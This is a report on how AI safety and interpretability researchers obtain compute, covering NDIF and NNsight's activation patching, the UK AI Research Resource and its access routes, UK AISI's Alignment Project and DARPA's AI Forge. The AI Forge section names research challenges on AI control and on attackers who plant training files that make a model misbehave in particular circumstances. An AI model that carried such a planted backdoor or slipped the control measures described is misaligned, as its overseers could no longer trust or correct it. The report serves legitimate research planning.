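Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, the software most of them already use to build neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with two prompts, one asking for the city where the Louvre is located and one asking the same about the Colosseum. The experiment tests what happens if part of the model's internal state for the Colosseum replaces the corresponding part for the Louvre. Run through NDIF, it would go as follows:

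1. The researcher names a model in NNsight on an ordinary laptop. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, with the shape of each layer but none of the parameters.
2. The researcher writes the instructions: run both prompts, take the output of the sixth layer at the last token of "Colosseum", put it in place of the same layer's output at the last token of "Louvre", and save the final answer. NNsight records these operations as a graph and does not execute them yet.
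3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where it joins a queue for the chosen model. If the model is spread over several GPUs, each of them receives the full set of instructions.
4. The model processes the prompts. At the sixth layer the server makes the replacement, and the remaining layers continue from the altered values.
5. The server returns only the values that the researcher chose to save. The loaded model stays as it was, so the next user's experiment starts from the original.

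In this example, the answer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to the Louvre prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The researcher learns that the answer depends on the activations at that layer and token. This method, activation patching, works the same way on safety questions. A team could also collect activations without replacing them, for instance to train the political sycophancy classifier that Casper and colleagues describe.

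The graph must not contain a loop. An experiment cannot feed a value from a later layer into an earlier one during the same run, because the earlier layer has already finished. The researcher can instead run the model twice and use a value from the first run in the second. NNsight can send both runs as one request.

Processing data on the server also avoids large downloads. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each represents a token as 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, the layer outputs take up about 4.1 megabytes for one token and 4.1 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Downloading the outputs for that prompt would take more than a minute at 60 megabytes a second, the connection speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. A researcher who computes a summary on the server may need to download only a few bytes.

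Anthropic built a similar internal system, Garçon, for its own researchers. Garçon lets them run arbitrary code on a model, which according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues would make it unsafe for several users to share one copy. They therefore designed NDIF to accept only graphs of recorded operations. In June 2025, however, NDIF announced a version of NNsight that can run any code inside an experiment. This gives users more flexibility, but the server's safeguards presumably now have to do more to keep users' experiments separate.

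### The saving from a shared copy

Models usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives:

405 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 810 × 10⁹ bytes = 810 GB

An H100 typically has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than ten of them.

| Model size | Memory for parameters at 16 bits | Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
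| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 |

An experiment needs memory for activations as well as parameters, so a group that wants to run the 405-billion-parameter model would rent two eight-GPU machines. Ten groups running separate copies would occupy 160 GPUs and store the same 810 GB of parameters ten times.

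Interpretability researchers use such machines very unevenly. They may run an experiment for a few seconds, then spend several minutes studying the result. Keeping 16 GPUs ready for an eight-hour day takes 128 GPU-hours, or about $764 at the October 2026 price of $5.97 per GPU-hour. Ten groups that each ran their own copy of a model would pay $7,640 a day in total. If each group's experiments occupy the GPUs for less than a tenth of the day, all ten can share one copy for $764, or about $76 each. The saving shrinks if one group sends a job that runs for hours, because the others then have to wait. In the 2024 design, users took turns on a model, and the team planned to add a way to process several users' requests together.

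Sharing also saves the time spent loading a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured this on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a researcher's own machine, loading time rose almost in proportion to the model's size, while NDIF's users had practically no wait because the models were already in memory. Sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, activation patching was faster through NDIF.

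*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European trial of NDIF's software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, on eight GPUs with 48 GB each. Three models, with about 0.1, 8 and 71 billion parameters, took up all eight GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, the models needed only 158 GB of the 384 GB available. Some of the rest went to working memory, but much of it was idle because two models could not share a GPU. Hosting several models at once can therefore offset some of the large reduction in memory use that comes from pooling users on one model.

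### The survey of model sizes

Before NDIF opened widely, its developers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, tried to measure how far interpretability research had fallen behind the models of the day. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field. They excluded works that had no experiments, were published before 2019, or studied only closed models, custom models or designs other than the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Where a model had no published score, they estimated one from models of similar size.

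Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent on a test where guessing earns about 25 per cent. The strongest open models of the time scored well over 70 per cent. In 2019–2020 the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey probably understates the gap in one way, since it credits each paper with its largest model even if most of the work was on a smaller one. It may overstate the gap in others, since it excludes closed models, and with them companies' work on the internals of their own systems. Few if any of the papers could have studied Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open model in the comparison, because it came out only in July 2024.

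The survey also did not ask researchers why they chose small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect engineering and infrastructure barriers, because the choice persisted after better open models appeared. That is plausible for the largest models. Bau wrote in a July 2024 memo that research becomes impractical for most academics at about 100 billion parameters. But many of the surveyed papers used models far below that size, even though a single GPU could have run a better one. Small models require less compute for repeated experiments, and researchers can build on earlier findings about them. A service like NDIF removes engineering and infrastructure barriers but does little to change preferences based on these advantages.

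These figures describe the field up to 2024. The team's 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, still cites a survey of 184 papers, apparently the same one, so it doesn't show whether the gap has since narrowed. Small models have also improved, so researchers can now study a fairly capable one without a large machine. MMLU scores could therefore converge even if academics never studied the largest models.

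### Use since 2024

NDIF counted 32 papers that had used the service by April 2026. The June copy of its home page gives more than 110, but the two figures are not comparable because the larger one includes papers that used NNsight, which also runs on a researcher's own hardware. Neither figure separates safety research from other work, and the 2026 abstract highlights results on how models represent several languages, reason about other people's beliefs and process sentences.

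NDIF's clearest connection to safety is ARBOR, a collaboration between several laboratories that began in February 2025 to study how reasoning models work. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers want to know whether the steps reflect the computation that produces the answer. NDIF offered participants DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These were Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its full 671-billion-parameter model, so findings about them may not hold for the original. So far, there is stronger evidence that NDIF supports interpretability in general than that it has changed the course of safety research.

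The European trial was small but provides more detail about users. Over six weeks in May and June 2025, 16 researchers from seven countries, chosen from 29 applicants, tried the Ansbach system. Requests peaked at more than 700 in a day. Heithoff and colleagues report average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, but also slow downloads of activations, occasional freezes and some crashes when a model ran across several GPUs. The crashes matter most for large models, which are the main reason to have such a service.

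### Dependence on open weights and public money

NDIF gives researchers access to the internals only of models with published weights, so they cannot use it to study a behaviour that has so far appeared only in closed models.

Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, hoped that companies would eventually host closed models in the same way, for research and safety audits. This would be a form of the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues propose. To prevent theft, Bau suggested limiting outgoing data so tightly that copying a model would take months or years even with all users' combined bandwidth. If copying an 810 GB model had to take a year, all users together could download about 2.2 GB a day, roughly half the size of the layer outputs for a single 1,000-token prompt. Researchers could work within such a limit if they saved only summaries,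 but not if they needed raw activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider hosting under companies' security requirements technically feasible, but the models that NDIF features are all still open-weight.

A developer that stops publishing models cannot withdraw the copies already in circulation, so the service would keep its current models, but they would gradually become outdated. Llama 3.1 405B was more than two years old by late 2026. Newer open models can also be too large for the hardware. Eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or the full DeepSeek-R1 at the 8 bits in which DeepSeek released it, but not both at once. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would not fit.

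By August 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million of the $9 million award, according to HigherGov, and the agreement ends in April 2028. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, also supported six of the researchers behind the 2024 paper, including Bau. The code is open, so if NSF did not renew its support, universities could run their own versions, as Ansbach did. But they would have to find their own GPUs, and most academic groups cannot afford enough of them to run a 405-billion-parameter model.

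## The UK AI Research Resource

The British government has responded more directly to the shortage of GPUs, by paying for AI supercomputers at two universities and giving researchers free time on them. It announced most of the first-phase funding for this programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), at a summit on AI safety, and promised that the machines would support work on the risks of advanced AI. AIRR has since become a general resource for science and business, with no computing time reserved for safety researchers outside government.

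### From the safety summit to the Compute Roadmap

The government set aside £100 million for AIRR in its spring 2023 Budget. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, raised this to £300 million on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit. The new money added a second machine, Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, alongside the Isambard-AI supercomputer already planned for the University of Bristol. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the public body that funds much of British research and helps to run AIRR. According to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* (2023), Donelan said Dawn would cement Britain's place "as a world-leader in AI safety". The government also promised its Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, priority access to AIRR.

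The government expected Isambard-AI to open in summer 2024, but it formally launched in July 2025, although some researchers had early access to the new chips in the months before. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated AIRR for the government, still found the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure, as Salmon reported in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (2026).

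Plans beyond those two machines were less secure. After Labour took office in July 2024, the government paused a publicly owned exascale supercomputer (one able to perform at least a billion billion calculations a second) planned for Edinburgh. Salmon writes that Labour and its Conservative predecessors argued at length over whether anyone had allocated money for it. In January 2025, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan called for at least 20 times as much public AI compute by 2030. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, complained in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the plan did not mention the exascale programme.

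Ministers restored the Edinburgh machine, with up to £750 million, in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July. They also promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030. One exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ calculations a second. In 2025 AIRR had 5,448 chips in Bristol and 1,024 in Cambridge, so the starting figure works out at:

21 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 6,472 chips = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second per chip

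That is about eight times the rate assumed earlier when estimating the cost of one training run. The government measures peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, the kind AI chips do fastest, and real training never reaches that peak. The 20-fold target also doesn't require 20 times as many GPU-hours, because a newer chip does more in an hour.

Much of the AIRR's growth will come in 2028 or later. In June 2026 the prime minister announced a further AIRR supercomputer with a budget of £750 million. Its first phase should open in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, then the science department. DSIT was still looking for a site in August 2026. It plans to spend £400 million on specialised chips for inference and the other £350 million on standard hardware and the data centre. The machine should suit safety evaluations,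 which run finished models many thousands of times, better than experiments that train new models.

### The machines in late 2026

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100 generation. That is four times as many as the five NAIRR systems of the same generation have between them. It ranked 15th in the world in November 2026, down from 11th a year earlier. If all its GPUs ran all year, it would deliver:

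5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 47.7 million GPU-hours

Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, puts the machine's cost at £225 million and its use at more than 90 per cent of capacity. Over five years at 90 per cent use, the purchase price comes to about £1.05, or $1.40, per GPU-hour. Electricity and staff raise the true cost, but $1.40 is well below the $2.35 per GPU-hour that a one-year H100 contract cost in March 2026. Public ownership therefore looks like reasonable value as long as the machine is heavily used.

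Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs, supported more than 350 projects before Cambridge replaced it with Zenith, according to the health technology news site HTN. In January 2026, the government had announced £36 million to increase the centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its main entry route on 15 October 2026.

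Each node (unit) of Zenith has eight AMD MI355X GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, so a node has about 2,300 GB. One node could hold a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, which is too large for any of NDIF's machines, and still have some room for activations. Interpretability researchers may find this capacity more useful than Isambard-AI's greater size, but many of them write code for Nvidia chips and might have to adapt it.

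### Routes to computing time

The government's roadmap divided AIRR's capacity into general use, "mission-driven" science, and dedicated tracks for UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, a state venture fund of up to £500 million. The government promised "big bets over small wins" rather than spreading capacity thinly. None of the routes below covers salaries.

| Route | Who can use it | Award per project | Share of a year of Isambard-AI | Position in late 2026 |
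|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 0.02% | Open |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | 0.04% | Open |
| Innovator | Teams from universities, companies and other organisations | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over 6 months | 0.1% to 0.3% | Closed in January 2026 |
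| AI for Science call | Universities, public research bodies, charities and companies | 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours over 6 months | 0.4% to 2.1% | Closed in December 2025 |
| AI open access call | Universities, companies, public bodies and others | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | 0.1% to 2.9% | Closed in July 2026 |
| Cloud access call | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | None; uses commercial clouds | Closed in July 2026 |
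| Sovereign AI Unit | Selected start-ups | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | 2.1% | First round closed |
| UK AISI's track | The institute | No size given in the roadmap | Unknown | Dedicated |

Gateway is the usual route to AIRR access. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of the delivery team gives each proposal a light review. The reviewer looks for a new use of AI, clear outputs and a connection to government policy, then places the proposal in one of three tiers. Every two weeks, UKRI distributes the available hours to the top tier and then the middle one. It draws lots if there are too many good proposals and favours people who have never used AIRR. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying, whereas NAIRR applicants may wait three months just for a decision.

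A small safety non-profit can apply to Gateway, but the terms may be less generous than for a university. Companies and other non-academic organisations that do industrial research must pay part of the project's costs. For a small organisation, the compute can make up at most 70 per cent of the total, so it must spend at least £3 of its own money for every £7 of computing time. This spending can include software development and staff training.

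The larger calls are more competitive. The UK government's *AI open access call* of 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the machine's annual capacity. That was enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. UKRI used distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. Each applicant received up to five proposals, and anyone who did not return the reviews on time was disqualified. UKRI assigned proposals so that reviewers could not improve their own chances by marking down a rival. It again used tiers and a partial lottery.

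This method finds many reviewers quickly, but they come from whichever fields the call attracts. A proposal on deceptive behaviour in language models could end up with reviewers who work on fusion or proteins. Applicants were also asked for evidence that they had used GPUs before and that their research depended on having more. Like NAIRR's criteria, this request helps a team that has already done the experiment on a smaller scale.

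The government chose to rent capacity for the cloud access call. Small and medium-sized companies had one week in July 2026 to apply, and the government aimed to select about 20, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call*. Universities could not apply. At the October 2026 price of $5.97 per H100-hour, £400,000 would buy about 89,000 GPU-hours.

Start-ups can also get compute through the Sovereign AI Unit. An award of 1 million GPU-hours is about 2 per cent of a year of Isambard-AI, or 114 GPUs running continuously for a year. Renting that much compute at $5.97 per GPU-hour would cost nearly $6 million. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes the first seven companies, which include the developer of a coding assistant, a firm that designs microbes in automated laboratories and another that applies AI to biology and medicine.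 None of the seven descriptions mentions AI safety.

The unit received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion article by an employee of a company that sells compute. Running that many GPU-hours would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. Applicants may ask for more than they need when access is free, so the total is a poor measure of how much they would use.

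Even so, there are clear signs of pressure on AIRR. London Economics found that it had enough capacity during the period studied, when 43 universities ran 414 projects, but warned that the newer allocations, especially those to start-ups, were beginning to strain the system. Olson reports that some applicants have asked for ten times the computing time available. UKRI has also set aside 6 million GPU-hours over three years for one group of research fellows, according to its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. The government can also pause projects from the open access call to make way for high-priority work or an urgent national need.

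Estimates of national demand are little help in judging how large AIRR should be. A second consultancy, Technopolis, put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, as Salmon reports, and thought national programmes met about 15 per cent of demand for advanced compute. If both figures referred to the same demand, those programmes would deliver at least 5 billion hours a year, roughly a hundred times the capacity of Isambard-AI, so the two figures presumably measure different things.

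### Safety in the calls

None of the three main calls for large research projects listed AI safety or alignment among its priority areas. Their wording left varying amounts of room for safety work.

The first call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), was open for a week from 30 June 2025. It covered four areas: biosciences, materials discovery, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research, "especially embodied AI" (AI in robots and other physical systems). Fundamental research could cover interpretability or training models to resist manipulation, and a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks might have fitted under national security. However, only universities and public research organisations could apply, which excluded independent safety groups.

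The November 2025 call was open to charities and companies but covered a narrower range of subjects. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) lists materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. Applicants could also propose AI-driven research and scientific discovery, which the government defined as new models and virtual systems for automating science. A team working on scalable oversight could have argued that automated scientists need reliable supervision, but a team studying why a chatbot misleads its users would have found it harder to show that its work fit the call.

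The 2026 open access call kept the same sciences but widened the last category to include "novel algorithms and software tools". Interpretability researchers build such tools, so they had a stronger case for access than in the November call. Both calls also asked applicants about ethical or responsible research, but that criterion covers how a team conducts its project and applies to cancer projects too.

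Gateway is the AIRR route that comes closest to listing safety as a subject. Its examples include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, explain their decisions clearly, and detect and reduce bias. AIRR therefore explicitly covers robustness and interpretability, but only on a route with a limit of 10,000 GPU-hours. The examples do not include alignment or dangerous capabilities, though UKRI says the list is not exhaustive.

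Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" as a focus area for start-ups that want time on AIRR. The unit's procurement scheme also has a challenge on the safe adoption of AI agents, but this is a contract to supply government with a way to manage risks, and academics could not easily use it to pay for open-ended research.

Launch announcements changed in a similar way. In 2023 Donelan presented Dawn as a contribution to AI safety. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* announces Dawn's replacement as a machine for cancer, climate and clean energy. NAIRR's calls changed in the same way, but less. AIRR's founding announcement mentioned safety, but its later calls for large projects never made safety a category under which researchers could apply.

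Some of the 414 university projects may well concern safety, since researchers could have won computing time under general headings, as some did at NAIRR. The total is not broken down by subject.

### UK AISI's guaranteed compute

The safety purpose of 2023 remains clearest in the government's own use of the resource. In action 5 of the roadmap, ministers guaranteed dedicated compute for UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. UK AISI can use its capacity to evaluate models, red-team them (attack them to find weaknesses) and analyse the risks of the most advanced systems. It decides how to divide the time between projects, so it does not have to go through the thematic calls or the lottery and should be able to start urgent work without waiting for UKRI.

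The roadmap does not specify the size of this guarantee, in GPU-hours or as a percentage. One per cent of Isambard-AI is about 477,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for 32 training runs like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. A guarantee of 1 per cent would cover a modest research programme, while 10 per cent would make UK AISI one of the largest users of the machine.

Olson writes that about three quarters of Isambard-AI's time goes to academic research and a quarter to companies. These shares account for all of the time without listing any for UK AISI, but they are approximate and may leave out the dedicated tracks or count the institute's work as research. Without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the guarantee is large or whether UK AISI uses all of it.

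The guarantee also does not by itself help academics. UK AISI tests companies' models before release and does its own research, and it chooses projects based on what the government needs to know. It could give outside researchers some of its computing capacity, and its Alignment Project offers them compute as well as grants.

British safety research may also get compute from Nvidia, which on 14 October 2026 pledged computing resources worth $50 million a year for five years, mainly for testing the safety of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. The donation will support work at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London. At $5.97 an hour, a year's pledge would rent about 8.4 million H100-hours, slightly more than the whole budget of the 2026 open access call, but the actual amount depends on the price Nvidia puts on its own hardware.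 Safety is the stated purpose of the pledge, which was not true of any of AIRR's large calls.

### Fitting a safety experiment to the machines

British public compute has already contributed to at least one well-known safety study, since the *Deep Ignorance* team ran its tampering tests on Isambard. Each test of this kind is a fine-tuning run that tries to restore the dangerous knowledge. For a model of 7 billion parameters and an attack that uses 300 million tokens, the rule of thumb gives:

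6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 9 GPU-hours

A thorough study might test ten models, each under twelve attacks at five settings. That would require 600 such runs and about 5,250 GPU-hours, which fits easily within a Gateway award. The work would take about four weeks on a single eight-GPU machine, so a reasonably equipped university could do it without AIRR, although AIRR would save time and let researchers try more attacks.

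Training the three new models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which takes about 44,000 GPU-hours, would occupy a university cluster with 32 H100s for 57 days, with no other users and no failed runs. Less than a tenth of Isambard-AI could train them in half a week. A university with such a cluster could therefore do the experiment once, but this would considerably disrupt its other researchers' work. If the first results raised doubts about the data, few departments could spare the GPU time to repeat it.

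AIRR has the hardware for this experiment, but its access routes are a poor fit. Gateway provides 10,000 GPU-hours, and a team that has used more than 90 per cent of them can ask for another 5,000. The total of 15,000 would cover one run of 14,600 hours and leave only 400 to correct any mistakes. The team would also have to apply for the extra time partway through training. UKRI accepts several applications from the same researcher, but each must stand alone, which is hard to do when the three models are only useful in comparison with each other.

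The open access call fits much better. Its minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours would cover all three models and leave about 6,000 hours for tests, while the maximum of 1.4 million would be enough for 95 training runs. At that scale, which few universities could match, researchers could vary the amount of altered data, repeat runs with different random starting points and check whether an effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

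A safety team would have had to apply for that time by 17 July 2026, however, and present its work as AI for scientific discovery. In November 2026 the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page listed only Gateway and Rapid Access under its guidance for applicants, and Rapid Access is for companies. A university team with a good design for a three-model experiment would have to wait for another large call or find a partner with its own compute.

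## Safety research calls that include compute: the Alignment Project and AI Forge

AIRR and NAIRR offer computing time to all of science, and safety researchers have to fit their proposals to what each call asks for. In two newer programmes, the funders instead choose a set of safety questions first, then offer money, compute and expert help to teams that will work on them. UK AISI opened the Alignment Project in July 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, launched AI Forge with NSF in June 2026.

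### What the Alignment Project offers besides money

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks for work on two problems: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not make the attempt. Universities, non-profits, companies and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, whereas NAIRR and AIRR require a link to an American or British organisation. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describe most of what a successful team could receive:

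| Support | Supplier | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Governments, companies and philanthropies in the coalition | Usually £50,000 to £1 million, paid monthly in arrears |
| Cloud computing credits | Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other providers | Amount agreed for each project |
| Dedicated hardware | Not named | On request, for security or safety reasons, in proportion to the project |
| API credits | Not named | Amount agreed for each project |
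| Expert help | UK AISI's Alignment team and outside specialists | During the application and the project |
| Venture capital | Private funders | For companies, in exchange for shares |

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's home page, mentions the API credits, which would let a team test commercial models as well as train its own. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the institute designs each package around the sum requested, the project's length, the type of organisation and its technical needs. Applicants had to plan with some uncertainty because UK AISI had not yet announced how it would distribute the AWS credits.

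Credits are especially useful to small organisations because a non-profit that relied on a cash grant from the programme would normally have to pay for computing first and claim the money back. Training the three new models for an experiment like *Alignment Pretraining* would cost about $263,000 at Amazon's October 2026 price, and on a large cluster the whole bill could arrive in one month. Grantees can spend cash on computing too, but not on equipment they would use mainly after the project ends, so a department could not use the programme to build a lasting GPU cluster.

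UK AISI also assigned each shortlisted team a Research Sponsor, one of its own experts, who spent three or four weeks helping the team improve its methods and match its budget to the research. Sponsors do not sit on the panel that assesses the final proposals. After the award, the team and its sponsor typically speak once a month. UK AISI wanted applicants from fields new to alignment, and an economist or mathematician may gain more from this advice than from GPUs.

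The researchers own what they produce but must give the programme a free worldwide licence to use it. UK AISI does not negotiate its standard funding agreement, though the other funders may set different terms. Any limits on publication depend on the funder and the project. This is less predictable than NAIRR's rule that results must be open, but it allows dangerous findings to be withheld.

### The first round

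UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Meanwhile, new partners had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million.

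The £27 million total averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. UK AISI does not separate cash from compute in that total. A team that received £450,000 entirely in cash could buy about 100,000 GPU-hours at $5.97 an hour. The three-model experiment would use a little under half of those hours, leaving roughly £250,000 for staff. A team with the minimum grant of £50,000 could afford about 11,000 hours, too few for even one of the three runs.

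The projects need very different amounts of compute, as five of them show. UK AISI describes three:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The project includes training the checking component to act as little as possible on goals of its own.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
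- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department, describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

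Van Roy's project and the economists' are mainly theoretical and probably need little compute. LawZero has to train models, and the Stanford algorithm needs tests "at meaningful scale", so these two are the most likely to need a lot. Duchi's could be mostly statistical theory or include sizeable experiments. Scaling two out of five up to all 60 projects would give about 24 compute-heavy ones, but even if the five were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 4 projects to 50. They are not random, since UK AISI chose three of them to illustrate the range of the portfolio. A useful count would require each project's compute budget.

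In February 2026, UK AISI and the government both announced a second round for that summer, but none followed. By August, UK AISI said it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It also said the full £27 million had been awarded in the first round. That had been the size of the whole fund in February, so the first round may have used up money once meant for the second.

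UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000, could also provide compute case by case, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

### The AI Forge challenges

AI Forge follows a recommendation in Trump's AI Action Plan that DARPA lead a research programme with NSF and US CAISI on interpretability, control and robustness. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on the main research problems, and DARPA, NSF and US CAISI guided the final list. DARPA's *AI Forge* report sets out 15 challenges for university teams, five in each of the three areas. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months.

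The interpretability challenges are about making explanations useful to people who operate AI systems. One is to find the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. The remaining three cover automated explanations that stay faithful to the model, the plans and actions of AI agents, and ways to judge AI-produced science when human reviewers have less expertise than the system.

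AI control covers ways to keep AI systems within the limits that people set and to correct them when they stray.

Adversarial robustness means that a system keeps working properly while someone attacks it. The first of the five challenges concerns training data, where an attacker can plant a few files that make a model misbehave in particular circumstances. The second concerns attackers who probe a system repeatedly, and the third concerns groups of agents in which an attacker has taken over one or more members. The fourth concerns systems that keep learning after deployment. The fifth is to develop benchmarks good enough to support decisions about whether to deploy a system.

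These challenges require different kinds of access. A team looking for causal mechanisms needs open weights or a closed model's internals, while one tracing failures from the outside may need only an API and good records. A study of planted training data may require training several models from scratch. A general offer of "access" could therefore leave some teams unable to start, even if it suits others.

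### What AI Forge promises in compute and models

DARPA writes in the report's introduction that the programme will provide university researchers with "access to frontier-scale compute and models", but does not specify a number of GPU-hours, name any models or explain how deeply researchers may examine them. NSF was more cautious in June, saying that the programme "aims" to provide this access.

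*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's online platform, summarises the more specific rules for the first application cycle. Teams would use cloud services and had to estimate the compute or model credits that their research required. An ordinary project budget was capped at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads. Cloud costs did not count towards the main total, so a team did not have to give up staff to get more compute. Teams had to justify their compute estimates, but there was no fixed limit, so they had some reason to estimate generously.

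Model credits normally pay for API use. The rules do not mention access to a closed model's internals, so teams working on the causal interpretability challenge will probably use open-weight models unless a company offers that access. NDIF or a public cluster could already support much of that work, but AI Forge would also pay the researchers.

Beyond the January workshop, the companies will join universities and government agencies in the forum that guides the programme. DARPA also reserved the right to show company representatives what universities submitted in response to its June request for information. In that request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA said it expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. In a letter to researchers, reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge,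 presented the programme as a way to pair universities with the companies' "massive scale, compute, and capabilities". He did not say which companies would contribute or how much.

Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. Riverside Research, which administers the process, passes the proposals to a Governing Council. The council chooses teams to present at a Pitch Day and then selects the winners. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs separate approval.

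The first cycle had closed by August 2026, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, which listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page still listed no awards in October. A US Department of War release, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge. That would pay for about 26 projects at the first cycle's per-project cap if none of it went on compute or administration. So far AI Forge has a detailed research agenda and a plausible way to supply compute, but there is no evidence that university teams get what they need.

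### The case for bundling

The main practical advantage of a bundled award is that a team can get staff and compute at the same time. A US team that wins a grant and then applies to NAIRR may spend nearly a third of a one-year project waiting. The same delay would use up most of the four to six months that UK AISI recommended for projects it funded directly. The US team might also get no compute at all, as happened to some well-reviewed projects in NAIRR's first round.

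A bundled award can still start slowly, and for some teams hiring and contracts will cause more delay than the wait for GPUs. UK AISI asked for projects to begin within about two weeks of a signed agreement. Applicants objected that they could not recruit anyone so fast, and AISI agreed to let them add hiring time to their plans. AI Forge winners must first negotiate subcontracts, and DARPA asked universities whether they had ever completed one within 30 days.

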